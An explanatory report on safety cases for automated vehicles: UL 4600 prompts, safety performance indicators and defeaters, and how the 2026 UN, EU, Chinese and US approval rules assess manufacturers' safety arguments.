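The company has to measure both error rates because it can easily improve one by making the other worse. If the software reports a pedestrian on weaker evidence, it might miss one pedestrian in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000, but brake for nothing every 50 kilometres instead of every 1,000 kilometres. An assessor who saw only the miss rate would think the car had become safer.

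Prompts can also change which people a company counts as pedestrians. The third edition added examples of people who may be present after a crash. A company that works through them has to check whether its detector recognises a tow-truck driver kneeling beside a wreck. If the training images show nobody in that position, the company has to collect images that do or argue that the car will stay clear of crash scenes.

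### Lists of things other people forgot

Koopman describes the prompts as a comprehensive list of "Did you think of that?" questions. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre marks on fresh black tarmac. UL's scope also includes a fire scene where a crowd has spilled into the street, hoses lie across the road, and injured people are calling robotaxis to take them to hospital. A company that worked through this example before launching in San Francisco would have had to consider fire crews.

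Because other people wrote the lists, they can include hazards that a company's own hazard analysis missed. For example, a prompt about objects on the road could have led the lorry company to consider the ladder, even though nobody there had thought of lost cargo.

The lists do not make a safety case complete. UL calls them non-exhaustive, expects design teams to add to them, and describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". The lists also become dated. Koopman expected a new edition every year or two. UL published the second in March 2022 and the third, which added lorries, in March 2023. The American National Standards Institute's shop gives the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. Its prompts predate the Cruise dragging incident and Waymo's trouble with school buses.

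UL deliberately leaves out the details of how to make sure that people, including those in supporting roles, do their part. In the Austin school-bus case, for instance, the safety case would have to identify the car's reliance on the remote assistant's answer, but the company would have to look elsewhere for ways to make that answer reliable.

### A safety performance indicator at work

A hazard that neither the company nor the standard's writers thought of may go unnoticed until the vehicles are in service, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. Koopman explains in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) that not every measurement qualifies. For example, how smoothly a car corners normally measures only comfort. The share of pedestrians that one camera misses becomes an indicator only when the company has worked out how many misses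 the rest of the system can tolerate.

Lagging indicators count harm and near misses that have already happened. Leading indicators, such as missed detections, are meant to give a warning before such events occur. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 doesn't allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

The robotaxi's perception claim could have this leading indicator:

| Part | Value |
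|---|---|
| Claim | The car detects at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians within 0.4 seconds |
| Measurement | Late or missed detections in a weekly sample of 100,000 recorded pedestrians |
| Threshold | 100 |
| Normal week | About 40 |
| First dark week of November | 140 |

Chance alone would make a normal week vary by about six either way, so a count of 140 means something has changed. The claim is now false, whatever evidence supported it at release. Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom work for Volkswagen companies, describe what the company should do next. It looks for the root cause, and might find that most of the extra misses were people in dark coats at dusk. Meanwhile, it restricts the service in proportion to the added risk, perhaps by driving more slowly at dusk or avoiding unlit streets, or in an extreme case by taking the whole fleet off the road. It then retrains the detector and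 corrects the safety case, which might gain a separate claim and threshold for dusk. If the count stays high despite the restrictions, the company has to tighten them.

An indicator, like the detection requirement itself, can hide a danger to a particular group. Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000 is pushing a bicycle. If the detector started to miss all of them, the weekly count would rise only to 90, which is below the threshold. To notice the problem, the company would need a separate count for people pushing bicycles, and it would have to think of that group first. It also needs another way to find people the car missed, such as a slower and better program that searches the recordings. The count would still leave out anyone that program also missed.

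Lagging indicators measure safety more directly but take much longer to reveal a problem. Koopman gives the example of a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the budget allows, so the company has to look at the whole fleet's record. If the true rate is exactly on budget, 26% of 100-million-kilometre periods will still contain two or more incidents. A company that waits for four incidents will have a false alarm in only 2% of periods, but it will miss an incident rate three times the budget in 65% of them. Even a fleet as large as Waymo's takes about 15 weeks to drive 100 million kilometres.

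The lorry company has no claim about ladders, and so no indicator for them. If a lorry hits a ladder, the crash will count against a claim near the top of the safety case, while every indicator further down looks normal. Ratiu and colleagues propose watching for this pattern with meta-SPIs, which are indicators of whether the other indicators work. A crash that no lower-level indicator warned of is good evidence that the set of indicators is incomplete, but that evidence is only available after the crash.

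### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false, or why the argument for it might fail. Engineers write defeaters into the safety case next to the claims they threaten. The robotaxi's claim about perception might have these:

- The claim may be false in heavy rain.
- The evidence may be weak, because the test recordings contain hardly anyone pushing a bicycle.
- The reasoning may not follow, because detecting a person within 0.4 seconds is no use if the person appears only two metres away.

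To resolve a defeater, the company has to show that it is wrong, change something so that it no longer applies, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the doubt about bicycles, the company could test the detector on 3,000 varied recordings of people pushing them. If it detected everyone in time, the company could be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than one in 1,000 such people. If it missed 200, the defeater would be true, and the company would have to retrain the detector or drop the claim and find another way to protect these people. The fleet's record of never hitting anybody with a bicycle does little to resolve the defeater if the cars have rarely encountered one.

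Some defeaters remain open at release. Ratiu and colleagues wrote 11 defeaters against their own argument for using indicators. One is that the system is so complex, and the world so open, that no set of indicators can detect enough of the flaws in a safety case. No test before release could refute this, so they use their meta-SPIs to look for signs that it is true. That is sensible, but the assessor still has to accept a safety case with a serious doubt unresolved.

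### Objections and Koopman's replies

UL 4600 has nearly 300 pages of clauses and prompts, so a team could end up ticking boxes instead of thinking about its vehicle. Koopman has replied to complaints about the length that "you only have to do the stuff that matters", and that the list is there to make sure nobody misses something that does. This answers the complaint about workload better than the one about box-ticking, since a tired team can decide too quickly that a prompt doesn't matter. The requirement to argue for each exclusion does more to prevent box-ticking, because it produces a written reason that others can challenge.

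The standard also sets no level of acceptable risk. UL puts that question outside the standard's scope, along with how to compare the severity of different losses. A company that tolerates one death per 100 million miles and a company that tolerates one per billion could both conform, with equally well-made safety cases. Koopman says that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of loss, which will not be zero. Leaving that rate open is reasonable for a committee of engineers, insurers and officials with no mandate to decide how many deaths the public should accept. But an outsider can learn little about the risk from conformance unless the company also discloses its acceptance criterion.

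A single number would not be enough to judge whether a vehicle is safe. In slides from a talk, Koopman (2024) adds conditions that no average measures, such as driving without negligence and showing no behaviour that would justify a recall.

The most fundamental objection is to safety cases themselves. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued that they invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe.

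Several features of UL 4600 go some way toward what Leveson wanted. Koopman presents the indicators as a way to detect when a claim the company believed is false, and an independent assessor has less reason than the designers to believe in the design. But the company chooses the indicators' thresholds and may employ the assessor. Defeaters come closest, because somebody has to write down how each claim could fail. They work best if that person gains nothing from the vehicle's release.

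In his 2024 slides, Koopman also asks what a safety case for "a given environment" means if nobody can know the environment in full. He suggests redefining it as an argument that engineering work has ensured the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints. This definition focuses on what the vehicle must never do, but the company still has to show that its constraints are comprehensive. That is the same completeness claim that the requirements-based argument has to make.

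Loba and colleagues object that UL 4600 provides neither a process nor requirements for constructing the argument. Koopman doesn't dispute this. He writes in his answers to common questions that the standard gives criteria for assessing a safety case but does not prescribe its form, which also keeps it from tying companies to outdated technology. The drawback is that each company has to design its own structure, and assessors have to learn a different one each time.

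### ISO/TS 5083 and the Open Autonomy framework

Companies can get some of the missing guidance from ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification on the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) treats the two documents as complementary. ISO/TS 5083 deals with the engineering: safety by design, risk criteria, several layers of verification, and monitoring after release. It also calls for a safety case that covers specific features in a specific environment. UL 4600 concentrates on how the claims, reasoning and evidence fit together, and it has a wider scope, which includes infrastructure, tools and safety culture.

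*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) offers a ready-made structure for a safety case. Wagner and Carlan work at Edge Case Research, which helped UL develop UL 4600. Their argument has three branches: the organisation deserves trust, it engineered the vehicle rigorously, and it deals properly with hazards that appear in operation.

The engineering branch relies on fault trees, which are diagrams of how combinations of causes lead to a hazard, with an expected rate for each cause. Suppose a car meets a half-hidden pedestrian once every 1,000 kilometres and fails to detect one in 1,000 of them. The predicted rate is then one dangerous miss per million kilometres. If cars in service actually meet half-hidden pedestrians every 200 kilometres, the prediction was five times too low, and the company has to revise the tree and the claims that depend on it. Field data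 can correct rates in this way only for causes that are already in the tree.

Wagner and Carlan admit that confidence is low at launch. Every indicator must be within its threshold by then, but the company has too little data to be sure the indicators will stay there. The decision to release therefore depends heavily on engineering rigour, safety culture and a commitment to keep measuring.

### What developers publish

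Uber's self-driving division published its safety case framework in July 2019, 16 months after the crash in Tempe. Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries, bought the division in 2021 and adopted the framework. Aurora has published the top four levels of its argument as a diagram. The main claims are that the vehicle drives proficiently, fails safely, improves continuously, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy company. Loba and colleagues point out that the published version includes no evidence for these claims.

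Waymo described its approach in a 2023 paper, which Wagner and Carlan summarise. The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and Waymo supports this goal with separate arguments about the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and its operations. Waymo judges the arguments and evidence using its own procedure, the Case Credibility Assessment. ULSE reports that Waymo and Aurora refer to UL 4600 in their safety documents, and that companies may use the standard as guidance rather than as a certification programme.

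An outsider can use such documents to check whether a whole subject is missing. Aurora's diagram, for instance, has a branch for the company's trustworthiness, which a purely technical argument would lack. Outsiders can also compare the broadest claims with public records, such as Waymo's crash data. But they can't see the thresholds, the breaches or the unresolved defeaters. When Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the recall, the public learned of it from the Austin school district and federal investigators. Nobody outside the company could tell whether an indicator had been breached.

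Wagner and Carlan have published the first nine levels of their framework and invite anyone to submit defeaters. Readers could challenge Aurora's four levels in the same way. But a doubt such as "the test recordings contain hardly anyone pushing a bicycle" concerns evidence at a much lower level, and only someone who has seen the recordings can argue it convincingly.

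## What approval rules require

A public authority can demand to see the thresholds, breaches and unresolved doubts that a company withholds from outsiders. It still can't establish that the company has thought of every hazard, so it has to approve or refuse the vehicle without that proof. The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving are the first global attempt to settle how authorities should make that decision.

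### The two UN instruments

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two instruments because countries admit cars to their roads in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other members recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that negotiators developed the two in parallel to keep the technical requirements the same.

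No. 185 is not yet in force. Under the legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that the rules would probably take effect in about a month. The GTR has no such date. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each country should start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and any country that finds it can't must explain why in writing.

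In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, described the drafts to WP.29. They rely more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and reports from service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The session report is in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of vehicle rules. The main parts fit together like this:

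| Part of the rules | What the maker does | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manages safety over the whole life of the ADS | Audits the system |
| Test environments | Shows that its simulations, track tests and road trials are credible | Assesses them |
| Safety case | Sets out claims, arguments and evidence for a particular ADS and ODD | Assesses the case, and may run confirmatory tests |
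| In-service monitoring | Reports serious events and broader trends | Uses the reports to check how the vehicles perform |

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft GTR sets no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach. The manufacturer must argue that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk, and the authority must decide whether the argument is good enough.

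### Required behaviour

The draft GTR does specify some behaviour. In clause-by-clause comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade body, notes that the ADS must obey traffic rules, that its driving "shall not cause collisions", and that after a collision it must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, adds that the ADS must react appropriately to priority vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably.

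Engineers learned the need for some of these rules from accidents. When Cruise's robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it, it would have broken the rule about staying put, and San Francisco's fire crews could have cited the rule on priority vehicles. But the rules are general, and "React appropriately to priority vehicles" doesn't settle whether a car waiting behind a school bus should move out of a priority vehicle's way. Waymo's software resolved that conflict wrongly. The maker still has to write the detailed requirements and argue that they are sufficient.

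The Alliance objects that no driving system can meet an absolute ban on causing collisions, since sensors get blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars need room to stop. It also warns that emergency staff may take a long time to reach a stationary car and direct it. The Alliance is right that the wording of the collision ban conflicts with the rest of the rules. A vehicle that causes one crash every 100 million kilometres can be free from unreasonable risk, but it would still break the ban. The Alliance wants regulators to judge collisions by the standard of unreasonable risk instead, which would remove the conflict but make approval depend even more on the manufacturer's argument.

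### Auditing the search for hazards

Auditors examine a safety management system mainly because they can inspect a company's search for hazards, but not a hazard that nobody has listed. The system covers risk management, staff competence and suppliers, and it continues after the vehicle goes on sale. Under proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the authority would check that the company's safety policy sets out its principles, recognises the risks inherent in automated driving, assigns responsibility and gives evidence of commitment.

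The Alliance argues that regulating a process does not guarantee a minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the judgement of the people involved. The lorry company with the forgotten ladder might well have passed a process audit. Uber probably would not have, because its operator training covered a hazard that its software design left out. An audit can therefore catch a hazard that one part of a company knows about and another has overlooked, but it is much less likely to catch one that nobody in the company has considered.

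### Credible simulators and confirmatory tests

Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence only if they can show that it is credible. As part of this, the draft GTR in some cases requires them to document the qualifications of the people who work on the simulation tools. The Alliance calls this extremely prescriptive and wants authorities to judge the simulator's results instead of employees' credentials.

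Comparing simulated results with real ones works well for common events such as braking or lane changes. It works less well for rare crashes, because there are too few real ones to compare. An assessor who can't check the results has to rely more on evidence of how the simulator was built, including the competence of its builders.

The authority may also run its own tests, called confirmatory tests because they mainly check evidence the maker has already supplied. In the European Commission's proposed explanation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the choice of scenarios depends on the vehicle's features, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. SAE, an engineering society, proposed wording under which these tests verify that the maker's testing was accurate, except for road trials, which nobody can repeat exactly (listed by GlobalAutoRegs).

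Suppose an assessor repeats 50 of a maker's 10,000 tests. If 5% of the reported passes are wrong, the assessor has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are wrong, the chance is about 40%. A small number of tests can therefore expose widespread careless or dishonest reporting. But they can't measure a failure rate of one in a million, and if they all come from the safety case, they can't reveal a scenario that the safety case leaves out.

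Another SAE proposal would help with omissions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would let the assessor name situations missing from the maker's tests, ask for evidence about them, and vary the tested scenarios to see whether the evidence is representative. An assessor who had seen a dozen other safety cases might ask the lorry company about lost cargo. Like UL 4600's lists, the question would give the maker a second chance to think of the ladder, but it would come from somebody who knows the vehicle.

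### How much coverage is enough

Paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 of No. 185 deals with the coverage of the manufacturer's tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* describes No. 185 as the first regulation to make manufacturers prove coverage of the ODD, and adds that miles driven do not count as evidence. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in this reading. The claim about miles goes too far, because real-world trials are one of the three kinds of testing that the rules require. Distance alone would not satisfy a coverage requirement, but it can still provide some evidence about the overall crash rate.

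In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on how to apply the paragraph. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) lists four items by which an assessor could judge coverage:

- the operational environment, such as types of road and weather
- behavioural competencies, such as merging or giving way
- types or categories of scenario
- compliance with the rules of the road

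A footnote in the proposal acknowledges that none of the four can robustly document coverage by itself. The proposal also refers to the items' "interdependencies", and a small example shows why that matters. Suppose a maker lists 6 environments, 8 competencies, 10 scenario categories and 5 road rules. Ten well-chosen tests could include every entry on all four lists, so the maker could report 100% coverage four times over. But the lists form

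6 × 8 × 10 × 5 = 2,400

combinations, and ten tests cover only one in 240 of them. Many of the rest will be impossible or harmless. Others may include a failure like the one with school buses, which needed a particular vehicle, a stop and two competing rules at the same time.

Judging four lists together is better than relying on one, because an omission from one may show up in another. A maker that forgot school buses in its scenario categories might still find them in the traffic rules, but the ladder might not appear on any of the lists. The draft GTR also requires makers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The Alliance points out that the draft gives no guidance on how many scenarios are sufficient or how to quantify foreseeability, and fears an infinite test space. The Commission's four items can help a maker find gaps, but they don't define how much coverage is enough.

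There is no final guidance on this yet. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, reviewed a draft in September 2026 and sent a revised version to WP.29 for possible adoption in March 2027. The latest version GlobalAutoRegs lists is dated 13 November. The guidance may not be binding even if it is adopted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to clarify the scope of the GID* describes a proposed introduction under which the document would add no requirements, its examples would be optional, and authorities would assess each safety case on its own merits.

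### The competent and careful driver

The closest thing to an acceptance criterion in the UN rules is the requirement that the ADS be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation on Britain's own safety principles, describes this as a higher standard than the average driver. British law sets the same minimum and also requires that automated vehicles make the roads safer overall.

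The department held workshops with members of the public, who moderately supported the standard but often found it somewhat ambiguous. They tended to describe careful driving by what a driver does rather than by crash statistics. The proposed UN guidance allows for both views. A manufacturer would have to explain how it determines and applies the concept, and could compare its vehicle with a reference driver, assess the vehicle's behaviour, or do both. The guidance would not favour any of these approaches.

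This freedom can determine whether a fleet passes. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 crashes with reported injuries per million miles, but nobody knows the figure for careful drivers. A maker that assumes careful drivers have 20% fewer of these crashes than average would set its limit at about 3.0 per million miles, and one that assumes 50% fewer would set it at about 1.9. A fleet with 2.5 would pass under the first assumption and fail under the second.

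Comparing an automated vehicle's behaviour with a human driver's leaves similar choices, such as when the comparison should start. Waymo's comparison after the crash in Santa Monica began when the girl appeared, so it left out how fast a careful driver would have approached the school.

Consumer Reports and the Alliance, which disagree about much else, both object that the standard lacks objective criteria. Consumer Reports accepts the comparison as a general concept but wants NHTSA to clarify how to measure equivalence. The Alliance thinks it is too early to put the comparison into law, and quotes NHTSA's admission in January 2025 that "the data, methods, and metrics" for such performance standards did not yet exist. A reasonable answer is that even a vague minimum excludes some arguments. For example, a maker can't defend its vehicle by showing that it drives no worse than the average motorist,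 an average that includes drunk drivers. But the standard is vague enough that two authorities could apply it honestly and reach opposite decisions about the same car.

### Reporting from service

Manufacturers must keep checking the safety argument after approval because it may have gaps. According to Consumer Reports' summary of the draft GTR, they must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, report on significant and critical events within a short time, and report periodically on broader trends. Each vehicle must also have a data storage system that records safety-relevant events.

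The draft's definitions of injury and damage affect what the authority learns. An injury counts if someone needs medical attention, and the Alliance objects that this could include a person who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. Physical damage counts if the vehicle has to be towed away, which may happen after a light bump that breaks a sensor. The Alliance would prefer the thresholds in NHTSA's Standing General Order, which already requires American companies to report certain crashes and which NHTSA has since streamlined. Broad thresholds lead to reports about trivial events, but they also bring in enough reports to reveal a pattern. An authority that waited for serious injuries would learn very little from a small fleet.

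Consumer Reports is more concerned about what the reports may leave out. It wants them to state whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, whether something failed, and whether remote staff were helping. Information about remote help would have been essential for understanding the school-bus incident in Austin in January 2026. Consumer Reports also wants the reports to include mileage. Without it, two companies that each report 20 injury crashes look identical, even if one drove 30 million miles and the other 5 million. Their rates would be 0.67 and 4.0 per million miles. The first is Waymo's record, and the second is slightly worse than the human benchmark.

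Authorities want indicators that warn of danger before people are hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of some such indicators on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving. This means that if one picks a crash and a stretch of normal driving at random, the distance looks more dangerous in the crash 88% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Time to collision scored 0.832.

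Such a score is useful for tracking trends across a fleet but poor for identifying individual dangers. A threshold that flags 80% of crashes might also flag about 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in a million ends in a crash, the maker would get around 250,000 false alarms for every crash flagged.

### The European Union, China and the United States

National and regional rules divide the work differently:

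| Rules | Position in early December 2026 | What the decision mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Countries may still object | The maker's argument, which an authority assesses before approval |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with amendments | Required performance and tests, with the maker's argument as a supplement |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published, applies from July 2027 | Specified behaviour, in more detail than the UN draft |
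| United States | NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance | The maker's own certification, with investigations and recalls afterwards |

The EU's rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), date from August 2022, and the current text is from 24 March 2026. According to *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026), a 2026 amendment added a route for automated valet parking and began to lift an earlier limit to small production series for that use. The recitals on EUR-Lex explain that an ADS is so complex that the maker's documentation has to supplement the performance requirements and tests. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives authorities guidance on running those tests and describing the ODD.

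Prescribed tests make it easier to compare makers, but a regulator who lists tests can overlook things, as an engineer can. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning body, found many omissions when it commented on the draft. The tests concentrated on other vehicles and covered cyclists and pedestrians too little. Wheelchair users and e-scooters were largely missing. No test covered a car turning right across the path of a cyclist going straight on, and the draft did not require a test of what the ADS does when it reaches the edge of its ODD.

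The draft also required the vehicle to avoid crossing pedestrians only at speeds of up to 5 km/h, which ETSC considered too low. Its effect is easy to calculate for the robotaxi that passes a parked van with a gap of 2.5 metres. The engineers assumed a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, or 5.8 km/h, which gave a limit of 13 km/h for a car that always brakes. At 5 km/h the limit becomes

6.5 × (2.5 / 1.39 − 1) ≈ 5.2 metres per second

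or about 19 km/h. A maker that designed its car around the prescribed value could pass the test and still be driving too fast for some of the people it will meet.

China published its mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers cars, buses and lorries at Level 3, where a person must take over when asked, and at Level 4, which doesn't require a person to take over. China's representative told GRVA in January that the national rules drew on the draft GTR but added further and more detailed provisions. For instance, if the person in a Level 3 vehicle does not take over, the ADS must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and be able to change lane to do so.

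Detailed behaviour rules leave less to argue about. An assessor can check directly whether a vehicle can change lane before it stops. Under a rule that relied only on the maker's argument, a company might claim that stopping in a motorway lane is rare enough to be acceptable, and the assessor would have to dispute its figures. But detailed rules can't cover what their writers did not foresee, and they may require something unwise in a particular place.

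In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which by law must be objective. NHTSA mostly acts once vehicles are on the road, as it did with Waymo and the school buses. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation on updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include safety cases, behavioural competencies, remote assistance, work zones and encounters with emergency services. These topics cover many of the problems robotaxis have had, but companies do not have to follow the guidance. To make any of this behaviour compulsory through a federal standard, NHTSA would have to define it in measurable terms, such as how far from a stopped school bus the car must wait.

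### Who sets the limit and who checks

ETSC's most serious objection to the EU draft was that manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria. It accepted that authorities would review the criteria, but argued that regulators should set the level of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet it. For example, a company offering automated parking might base its criterion on decades-old national accident figures for all kinds of vehicle, which could allow a system that makes car parks more dangerous than they are now. ETSC also wanted the limits to become stricter over time.

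An authority could publish a maximum rate of deaths and serious injuries for each type of service, revise it as data arrive, and let makers argue for stricter values. It would still need the maker's argument to judge whether a new vehicle stays below the maximum. The usual objection is that regulators lack the data to set good limits for every kind of service. That objection holds for a single limit covering robotaxis, lorries and parking systems, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the choice entirely to the company with most to gain from a lenient limit.

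Authorities also differ in skill. The Alliance says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the draft GTR, and that the draft does not make clear what qualifications auditors need or how often audits take place. When Switzerland asked about the competence that No. 185 requires of authorities, Britain's representative answered that the requirement applies to authorities that grant approvals, not to those that receive them. Under the 1958 agreement, if one authority is less able than the others, a maker could apply there and sell the vehicle in other countries.

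UN negotiators are trying to reduce these differences through common guidance and workshops on applying the rules. The workshops began in October 2026. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs identifies requirements in No. 185 that have no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Japan has proposed a study of end-to-end driving models because it is difficult to see how they reach decisions or to trace the cause of a crash. Another British paper suggests considering what an ADS must do when expected remote support does not arrive.

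Consumer Reports fears that without independent assessment, an American safety case would amount to self-attestation that nobody reviews. The Alliance replies that NHTSA has no legal power to approve vehicles before sale, and proposes that the agency audit documents instead. The draft GTR calls for an independent review but doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers. Internal reviewers would know the vehicle better, but an outside reviewer is less likely to share the company's assumptions.

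Makers have a legitimate reason to keep much of the evidence confidential. A safety case reveals design decisions, suppliers and known weaknesses, and the Alliance worries that competitors could learn from it and that American lawyers could use it in court. But ETSC, citing the diesel emissions scandal, wanted independent bodies to be able to collect the same raw data from vehicles in service without the maker's help. The Alliance suggests publishing redacted versions of what makers submit. If those versions kept the acceptance criterion, the mileage and the thresholds for each indicator, outsiders could check the maker's main claims against its record without seeing how the vehicle works.
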